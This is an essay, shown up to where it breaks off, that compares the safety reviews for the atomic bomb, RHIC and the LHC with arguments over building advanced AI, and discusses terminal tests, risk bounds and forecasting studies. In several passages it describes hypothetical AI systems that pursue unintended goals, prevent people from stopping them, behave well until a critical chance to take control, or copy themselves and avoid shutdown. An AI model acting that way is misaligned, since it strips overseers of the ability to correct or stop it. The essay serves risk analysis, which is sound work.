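# When building the system is the only test of its danger: advanced AI and the safety reviews of particle colliders

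## Background: experiments suspected of risking global catastrophe

Engineers usually learn how dangerous a machine is by running it. When an engine breaks on the test stand, they take it apart and build a better one. This works only if someone is left to learn from the failure. A terminal test is one whose bad outcome leaves nobody able to act on the result, so anyone who wants to know the danger has to find it out beforehand by some other means.

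Physicists have at least three times faced an experiment whose danger they could test only by running it, first with the atomic bomb in 1945 and later with two particle colliders. Each time, somebody raised the possibility of a global catastrophe, an event that kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity. Physicists analyzed the danger on paper, judged the experiment safe and went ahead, and the catastrophe did not happen. The same problem now comes up in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence.

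A collider drives two beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began operating in 2000. It was designed to collide the nuclei of heavy atoms such as gold to recreate, for an instant, the kind of matter that filled the early universe. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, started in 2008. It mostly collides protons, at much higher energies than RHIC, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

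In July 1999 John Marburger, the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory, convened a committee of physicists to examine three feared outcomes, which the laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?* lists. The first was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one, which would then spread and destroy all the matter it reached. The second was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet might pull in nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet. The third was a small black hole that would swallow the matter around it.

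The committee found no credible mechanism for any of the three. Its argument about strangelets relied partly on the collisions that cosmic rays have been causing for billions of years. The black hole question came up again with the LHC and needed a longer answer.

The fear about AI is that people could lose control of it. Developers may build systems more capable than people at most kinds of work, including planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Training shapes how such a system behaves, but developers cannot reliably tell what its goals are, so it could pursue goals that nobody intended. If it could also prevent people from stopping it, developers would be unable to correct the mistake and try again.

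### Bounds, conditions and expected deaths

Arguments about dangers of this kind often confuse risk estimates with risk bounds. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely something is, while a risk bound is an upper limit that the evidence puts on that probability. Suppose a machine has run 1,000 times without exploding. If its chance of exploding were above about 3 in 1,000 per run, 1,000 safe runs in a row would happen less than one time in twenty, so the record is decent evidence that the risk per run is below 0.3%. It is not evidence that the risk equals 0.3%, and the true figure could be zero.

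Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pressed this distinction in the debate over RHIC. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), he argued that the observations physicists cited for its safety gave upper bounds on the risk and were consistent with a true risk of exactly zero. Kent's rule for using a bound is to assume the worst it allows. If someone would refuse to go ahead with a risk equal to the bound, the bound alone can't reassure them. A bound might still help in combination with theoretical arguments, though Kent warns that the two are not independent, because deriving the bound also takes some theory.

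A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. A fair die shows a six one time in six, but if the result is known to be even, the chance is one in three. Risk figures from a safety review are nearly always conditional. They give the chance of catastrophe if the review's physics is right, written P(X|A), where X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound. A reader who takes that number as the unconditional chance of catastrophe assumes that the argument contains no mistake.

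Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. This puts a tiny chance of an enormous loss on the same scale as ordinary hazards. The figure isn't a forecast, since by far the most likely number of deaths is zero.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

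The first of the three cases began in 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described it in a 1991 interview, transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The group had been discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would start fusion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat might also start fusion in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If they released enough to heat the surrounding air until it fused too, the reaction would spread around the planet.

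Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, was alarmed and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe places the visit in 1942, but Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, places it in July 1943, at a lakeside house in Michigan. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who was better at calculation.

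The fullest written version of the work is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, Trinity, which took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The report is therefore an uncertain guide to what the physicists had written down by the time of the test. The government kept it classified until 1973.

The reasoning is a comparison of two rates. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote the gain, for each nitrogen nucleus and each second, as

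½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre of air, and Q is the energy that one fusion reaction releases. The term ⟨σv⟩ is the speed of the nuclei multiplied by their cross section σ, the effective target size each presents to another, averaged over all collisions in the hot gas. The factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen on nitrogen, so the three physicists followed a stated policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. They took σ from the geometric size of the nuclei, which assumes that every pair that touches will react. For Q they used 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a high value among the reactions they thought at all common.

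The heated air also loses energy through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and an electron gives off radiation when a nucleus deflects it. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without helping to sustain the reaction. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the "safety factor", is in the thousands at lower temperatures. It falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 near 10 MeV, or more than a hundred billion degrees.

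The margin of safety is wider than the 60% by which losses exceed gains, for two reasons. First, the gain is already an overestimate. Second, a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature, because the fast particles from each fusion travel tens of metres before they stop and would carry their energy out of a smaller volume into cold air. Heating a sphere 57 metres in radius would take the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material at perfect efficiency, even if all the energy went into the air. The physicists estimated that at most 1% of it would. They also found that in a larger fireball the escaping radiation collides with electrons on its way out and drains more energy from them, which should stop a spreading fire within a few hundred metres.

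Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called a chain reaction in air "impossible" in their summary, but were more guarded on their last page. There they concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spreading was less likely still. But they had modelled the fire as a flat front, and they allowed a "distant probability" that it could burn in some more complicated way. They noted that even a fire that died within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they thought further work "highly desirable".

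Bethe had reached the same conclusion publicly five months earlier, with a simpler argument. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, before the Navy's bomb tests in the Pacific, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, because the bomb's heavy casing and other inert parts absorb much of the heat. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times hotter, and even there the main reactions take millions of years, at least 10¹⁴ times as long as an explosion. The margin in LA-602 gets narrow only at a temperature about a hundred thousand times higher than Bethe's million degrees.

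The comparison with stars is an early case of using nature as the test, but Bethe counted it only as supplementary evidence because astronomers' figures for the temperature inside a star also come from theory. He based his main case on quantum mechanics at energies below those that laboratories already used, where experiments had always agreed with the theory. He granted that some scientists might still see a remote chance that the theory was false somewhere. He insisted that any improved bomb would need its own detailed review before a test.

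### Compton's three in a million

The famous number for the risk of igniting the atmosphere comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an account of a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above roughly three in a million, and the figures came out "slightly less". Neither Bethe's article nor LA-602 contains a probability of igniting the atmosphere.

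If Compton really held to that threshold, it was permissive. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk means about 7,000 expected deaths. The threshold is also hard to reconcile with another standard attributed to him, which gives no acceptable probability. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes him, via the philosopher Toby Ord, as demanding a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, without which nobody should ever make them.

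The origin of Compton's figure is unclear. Kent found no risk estimate in LA-602, nor any result from which someone could derive one. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about it through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe replied that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

Bethe had not always explained it that way. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, neither Bethe's own nor Konopinski's better ones, and so went on worrying. Buck's article has also been questioned. Ball points out in Nautilus that many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Kent is more inclined to accept the article, since Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look reckless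 with the future of humanity. Kent's reading seems more natural, though it rests on Compton's silence. In any case, the number has no calculation behind it, so it can only be evidence of what risk Compton would have tolerated, not of the physics.

The figure is nevertheless still cited, and the physicist Max Tegmark has named the chance of losing control of a very powerful AI the "Compton constant" after the episode. Popular accounts now often misquote the figure. Horgan, in an addendum, and Smith, in *Scientists Debunk the Scariest Scene in Oppenheimer*, both give it as one in three million. Buck reported three in a million, or about one in 333,000, so the misquoted risk is nine times smaller.

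In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley cited the number in the *Bulletin*. Bethe answered, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Government scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory agreed, and their *LLL comments on The Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975) extended the finding to weapons of unrealistically high yield. Air is too thin to ignite. The laboratory calculated that burning every nitrogen nucleus in it would leave matter and radiation together at less than about 17 million degrees, cooler than the stellar centres in Bethe's comparison.

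Bethe's answer is right about the bombs, since exploding a million of them would never ignite the atmosphere. But a probability can also measure how sure a person is entitled to be, and in July 1945 that depended on how far the physicists could trust a calculation that included an unmeasured reaction rate. Bethe trusted it completely. He told Horgan that his only worry during the test was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, had less information, and when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

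Teller took a position somewhere between them. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that, in his opinion, the risks had been greater at the first atomic bomb test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

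## The argument that only building can settle the dispute

The physicists who worried about igniting the air could calculate whether a fire would spread, but nobody has an equation for what a very capable AI system would try to do. Some people conclude that the only way to find out whether such a system would be dangerous is to build it.

This conclusion comes in a strong and a weak version. The strong version runs as follows:

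1. Whether a very capable AI system would cause a global catastrophe depends on how that particular system would behave.
2. No theory predicts its behaviour reliably, and weaker systems may behave differently.
3. So only the system itself can show whether it is dangerous.
4. People need to know, so they should build it.

The weak version is more modest:

1. Researchers cannot work out from theory alone how capable AI systems go wrong or how to make them safe.
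2. Systems somewhat weaker than the feared one resemble it closely enough for researchers to learn from them.
3. Those weaker systems cannot themselves cause a global catastrophe.
4. So researchers should build weaker systems, study them, and then decide whether to go further.

The two versions conflict over what weaker systems can teach. In the strong version, only the feared system can settle the matter because weaker ones are poor evidence, while the weak version relies on weaker systems as the main source of evidence. Someone who defends building AI by pointing to what developers learn from current models has therefore given up the strong version. The strong version's last step also doesn't follow from the one before it, because the answer might not be worth the risk even if building were the only way to get it.

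### Who argues for learning by building

Ben Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) is an early statement of the weak version. Goertzel was working on OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as generally capable as a person. The Singularity Institute, a small organization whose researchers feared that AGI would end the human race, had helped fund OpenCog, and Goertzel had been the Institute's director of research for a time. When he blogged about his plans, people influenced by the Institute told him that creating AGI without a proof that it would be friendly was equivalent to killing everyone.

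Goertzel granted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but complained that nobody had given a clear argument that this was likely. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as "artificial toddlers" and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and work towards a theory that fitted the results. Humanity would then choose what to do next, and one option he listed was to pause AGI development because of the risks.

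Goertzel also explained why he didn't expect theory to settle the dispute first. A mathematical proof covers an idealized computer, and applies to a real machine only if current physics is right. Nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like safety into a goal precise enough for a proof. And he suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. These are decent reasons to doubt that anyone will find a proof before the first AGI is built, but they don't show that researchers could learn what a superhuman system will do from experiments on artificial toddlers.

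OpenAI gives a similar reason for releasing its models in stages, which it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the release of less powerful versions as a way to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Going step by step is meant to avoid ever depending on a terminal test. The company adds that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models, and that it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

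OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) describes safety as a science in which the company learns "from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. In it, the company pins its hopes on studying safety empirically, partly to inform decisions such as whether the whole field should slow down.

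Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) extends the same reasoning to systems near human level. The company argues that some of the most serious problems may arise only in such systems, and that researchers may be unable to make progress on them without access to one. This is a problem for the weak version, because the more closely a system must resemble the feared one for the research to work, the harder it is to be sure that the system itself is harmless.

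People who think the danger is small often want evidence in place of theory. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting study that included some of these sceptics. One participant, under the alias Gus, objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". But most of the sceptics in the study said they would change their forecasts, even without a catastrophe, if real systems demonstrated the dangerous abilities that the theory predicts.

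None of these people holds the strong version outright, though their critics sometimes read it into what they write. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), takes OpenAI to imply that the only meaningful evidence about alignment is the kind that AI companies can gather. That reading seems too harsh, since OpenAI wrote "rather than *just* theoretical principles".

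Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a more practical complaint about the same page. He thought it biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company with that rule could believe only the weak version and still act on the strong one, because for some dangers the first incontrovertible evidence would be the disaster itself.

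### The case for not building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, agree that nobody has an adequate theory of AI. But they conclude that if people can learn only by building it, and the first serious mistake could kill everyone, people should not start. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to alchemists. It argues that pooling the world's talent in one careful project would not help, just as an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than a single alchemist can.

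They also doubt that such a project would stop if a safety test went badly. The Chernobyl operators went ahead with their fatal test in 1986 after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they know less about institutions than about AI, and two examples chosen because they ended in disaster can't show how often organizations ignore bad results. The worry is still serious for the weak version, because studying weaker systems makes people safer only if they are willing to stop.

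Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone has to build the system to settle the dispute. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they tell readers to weigh the arguments for themselves. Geoffrey Hinton puts the odds that AI kills everyone above 50%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with him, dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares take this disagreement as a sign of an immature field. They argue that immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. But AI developers can produce powerful systems without understanding how they work, so the immaturity of their field is not reassuring.

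Goertzel and his critics disagree mainly about the chance of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that people have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. If he was right, researchers have a long time to experiment safely. But if an early system could take off without warning, an experiment meant to help people decide whether to proceed might itself start a takeoff they couldn't stop.

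They also disagree about how much harm waiting would do. Goertzel expected AGI to cure diseases and help people survive other dangerous technologies, so he thought a delay would lead to more deaths. He also thought that nobody could persuade the human race to halt technological progress voluntarily. MIRI answers that a decent chance of extinction is reason enough to wait until someone works out how to avoid it.

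### Questions that science cannot answer in advance

Physicists faced a version of this problem with the LHC. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, law professor Johnson (2017) considers how a court should handle a lawsuit to stop a potentially catastrophic experiment. Johnson points out that a thorough risk assessment may need the very knowledge that the experiment is meant to supply. For example, one safety argument for the LHC relied on Hawking radiation, the predicted evaporation of black holes. No experiment had confirmed it, but the LHC itself might.

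Another of Johnson's examples is the number of dimensions in the universe. By one estimate he cites, a stable black hole inside the Earth would take billions of years to become a threat if spacetime has nine or more dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years if it has five. Physicists hoped to learn from the LHC whether extra dimensions exist.

A review can sometimes escape the catch-22 by checking whether the system would be safe even under the worst assumption about what is unknown, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did with the unmeasured reaction rate of nitrogen. This is harder with AI because the worst assumption about a system's goals is that they are incompatible with human survival. A reviewer who assumes this needs a separate reason to think the system could not achieve those goals.

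Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named the wider problem in *Science and trans-science* (1972). He called a question trans-scientific if it is about facts and can be stated in scientific terms, but science cannot answer it. His first example was low-level radiation. If the effect found at high doses shrinks in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, roughly the yearly limit that standards bodies accepted at the time, should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Checking this directly at 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice.

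Weinberg's second example was reactor accidents. Engineers calculated the chance of a catastrophic accident from the known failure rates of components, and got figures of about one in ten million per reactor per year. He found such calculations suspect, partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Nor could anyone measure the rate directly, because at that rate 1,000 reactors would have to run for 10,000 years to produce one accident on average.

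In both examples the obstacle is cost, and someone with enough mice could get an answer and use it. A terminal test may be affordable, but nobody can use the answer if the result is bad.

Weinberg also doubted that science could predict how one particular person will behave. Physics succeeds, he noted, partly because all hydrogen atoms are the same, while people vary. In this respect AI systems are more like people than atoms. Physicists can learn a lot from one collision between two gold nuclei about other such collisions at the same energy. Two AI models with different training can behave quite differently, so evidence about one is less useful for predicting how the other will behave.

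In a letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, a correspondent replied to Weinberg and proposed separating questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. The difference matters for AI because researchers may one day be able to read a system's goals from its inner workings. If so, whether a given system is dangerous is a question of the second kind, which is a reason to wait before building it.

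### What a terminal test is worth

A test helps with a decision only if its result could change what people do. Suppose a group must decide whether to build a system without knowing whether it is safe or destructive. The group has four possible plans.

| Plan | If the system is safe | If the system is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | No benefit, no harm | No benefit, no harm |
| Build, and carry on whatever happens | Benefit | Global catastrophe |
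| Build as a test, and stop if the result is bad | Benefit | Global catastrophe |
| Run a reliable, harmless test first, and build only if the system passes | Benefit | No benefit, no harm |

Building the system to test whether it is dangerous has the same outcomes as building it regardless of the danger. The builders may intend to stop if it proves dangerous, but by then nobody would be left who could stop. So wanting to find out whether the system is dangerous is no additional reason to build it.

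As an invented example, suppose the group puts the chance that the system is destructive at 10%, and counts the benefit of a safe system as 1 and the loss from a destructive one as 100. Building then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, whether or not the group calls it a test. Not building has a value of 0. Running the harmless test first, and building only if the system is safe, has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the group should be willing to give up as much as 0.9 in value to run that test.

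This doesn't rule out building in every case. If the loss were 5 instead of 100, building would have an expected value of 0.4, and the group might reasonably go ahead for the sake of the benefit, though not for the information.

Surviving one run does tell people something about the next. Suppose the group thinks there is a 10% chance that each run of a machine carries a 50% chance of destruction, and a 90% chance that the machine is perfectly safe. It runs the machine once and survives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine is the dangerous kind is now

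(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

After a second survival, the group's suspicion falls to about 2.7%, and after ten it falls to about 0.01%. This treats survival as ordinary evidence, which is open to question because only survivors can observe it. The group has good reason to feel safer, but the first run, which lowered its suspicion by about 4.7 percentage points, carried a 10% × 50% = 5% chance of destruction.

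A terminal test never offers a better rate of exchange than one for one. Let *p* be the prior probability that the machine is dangerous, and *q* the chance of destruction on each run if it is. A run then destroys everyone with probability *pq*, and survival lowers the probability that the machine is dangerous by

*pq* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)

Since *q* is at most 1, the fraction is also at most 1, so surviving a run can never lower suspicion by more than the chance of destruction that the group accepted. A machine that would destroy the world on one run in a hundred is less dangerous to test, but the test is also less informative. Surviving one run would lower a 10% suspicion only to about 9.9%.

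The calculation also assumes that every run uses the same machine. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so surviving the last model is weaker evidence that the next one is safe.

### Dangers that appear gradually

The objection to terminal tests does not apply if the first bad result is small. People who see a system do limited damage can switch it off and work out what went wrong. In that case, building a weaker system is close to the harmless test in the table.

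OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this kind. The company gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that using a system can reveal problems that preparation missed. It also shows an organization stopping after a bad result, though the temptation to restart a product is weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The method worked because OpenAI could still shut off access after the model had misbehaved.

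The value of such experience depends on how often a danger gives warning. Suppose again that the chance of a system being destructive is 10%. Developers first build a weaker version that cannot destroy anything. If the full system would be destructive, the weaker one visibly misbehaves 80% of the time, and if the full system would be safe, it never does. A clean record then lowers the probability of danger to

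(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

This is a bigger drop than the one from surviving the terminal test in the example, and nobody had to risk destruction to get it. However, the 80% is an assumption, and the true figure could be far lower for a system that behaves well until its first critical try, when it could first take control.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI will probably become far more useful before it can drive its own improvement, so he does not expect it to leap from harmless to catastrophic. But he argues that one model can still differ from the last in important ways that make the old precautions stop working, and that developers will respond too late if they wait to see the effects of exponential progress.

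### Trying to settle the dispute by other means

Weinberg thought that once scientists had answered what they could, adversary procedures were the best way to handle the trans-scientific questions that remained. He had in mind procedures such as the licensing hearings for American nuclear reactors, where opponents could cross-examine the applicant. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a friendlier procedure for disputes about AI, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

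The institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical of the danger. The worried half were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in a relevant field. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than that of a global catastrophe, since it excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control of a large and prosperous human population.

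Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small movement did not come mainly from the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had started to pay attention.

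Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. It is also not unusual for people to keep their views after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects in general, found that about 34% of participants reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and about 41% said it was complicated.

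The participants also looked for cruxes, events that would shift their forecasts by happening or not happening by 2030. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. For the 33 most promising, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate how much the two sides should expect to disagree once they knew whether the event had happened.

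One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

This figure is less discouraging than it looks, because it averages over every way the question could turn out. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change their mind much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that they would later put the risk above 1%, their present estimate would have to be higher than 0.1%. But a rare, alarming test result could still raise their estimate a lot.

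A harder problem is that the two groups were mostly watching for different things. The worried participants would have learned most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways and whether new lethal technologies would appear. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the groups might have pictured the same result differently. If they heard that an AI had resisted shutdown, worried participants might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while sceptics might imagine an incident that only technically met the definition. People on each side could therefore interpret even a clear test result to fit what they already believed.

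The groups were closer on what AI would do over the next thousand years. Asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and very low human well-being, the median worried participant gave a probability of 40% and the median sceptic 30%. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of their dispute is therefore about speed, which forecasters can learn about by watching ordinary progress, without anyone running a terminal test.

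But a good record of forecasting AI's progress may not show who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, after 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The next questions resolve in 2030.

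METR (2025) and the institute have tried another approach, asking what a test result would mean before anyone has it. In a pilot survey, 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters considered several hypothetical results and predicted how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society given each one. METR's reason for the survey was that people still disagree considerably about how to interpret measurements of AI's ability to do AI research.

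Superforecasters have moved towards the experts on the broader question of how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 means a change comparable to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap roughly in half. The question did not measure the chance of catastrophe, and people who agree about the size of AI's impact can still disagree completely about whether it will kill them.

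## Using natural events as the test: cosmic rays and RHIC

Cosmic ray collisions may offer a way to test whether a particle collider is dangerous without running it. Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly single protons, that travel through space at almost the speed of light. They hit moons, planets, stars and occasionally each other, and the fastest carry far more energy than any particle in a collider. Marburger cited these collisions on Brookhaven National Laboratory's website to argue that RHIC "does not take us beyond the limits of natural phenomena".

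The cosmic-ray argument is that if collisions like a collider's could start a disaster, some natural ones would have done so already, and astronomers would see the damage. They see none, so the chance of disaster per collision must be small. If N natural collisions have passed without a disaster, the chance per collision is unlikely to be much above 1/N. A collider that makes n collisions then carries a total risk of at most about n/N, which is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

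*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match the LHC's collisions have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its working life. Natural collisions on Earth alone have therefore already repeated the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times.

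### The first count, for vacuum decay

Piet Hut and Martin Rees introduced this kind of count in 1983, prompted by the proposal to build RHIC. They wanted to know whether a collider could trigger vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light. If it had begun anywhere in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us, it would already have destroyed us. So Hut and Rees estimated how many high-energy collisions had occurred in that region.

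Marburger's committee (Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek) later updated the estimate. The first version of its report, by Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), and the revision, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, are both called *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

The committee estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei had already occurred at RHIC's energy. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the bound on the risk is 2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. This bound assumes that iron collisions are as good a test as gold collisions. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so counting only collisions between two such nuclei weakens the bound by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Hut and Rees also found that protons had collided often enough at 10⁸ TeV, about seven million times the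 LHC's design energy, for those collisions to count as safe.

A bubble of vacuum decay would spread regardless of how fast the collision debris was moving or what it hit next. Strangelets are more complicated because both of those factors could matter.

### What a strangelet disaster would require

According to Scientific American's *The Safety of Strangelets*, worried readers sent the magazine a large amount of mail after it described RHIC in March 1999. The July issue printed a letter about black holes with a reply from Wilczek, who dismissed black holes but brought up strangelets. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) suspect that this reply set off the public alarm, because Wilczek compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.

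The feared process begins when a negatively charged strangelet comes to rest in ordinary matter. Atomic nuclei are positive, so one attracts the strangelet and the two fuse. The larger lump is positive, which would normally stop it from absorbing more nuclei. But if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, the lump captures electrons until it is negative again, and then it can absorb another nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that a strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. If nothing stopped the growth, the planet would become a ball roughly 100 metres in radius.

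For this to happen at RHIC, four conditions would all have to hold. The committee gave reasons to doubt each of them.

1. *Strange matter is stable in bulk.* It would have to hold together without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Astronomers have found no sign of such matter. Physicists have also looked on Earth for abnormally heavy atoms, since a strangelet could pass chemically for a bizarre isotope of nitrogen, and found none. Calculations could not settle the question, and the committee called stability unlikely but not impossible.
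2. *Very small lumps last long enough to be dangerous.* A collision could make only a tiny strangelet. Particles at the surface of a lump are less tightly bound than those inside, and a small lump is mostly surface. Strangelets with the mass of fewer than about 10 to 30 protons are therefore unlikely to be stable.
3. *A heavy-ion collision can make one.* Strangelets are cold and fragile, while the collisions are extremely hot. The committee repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.
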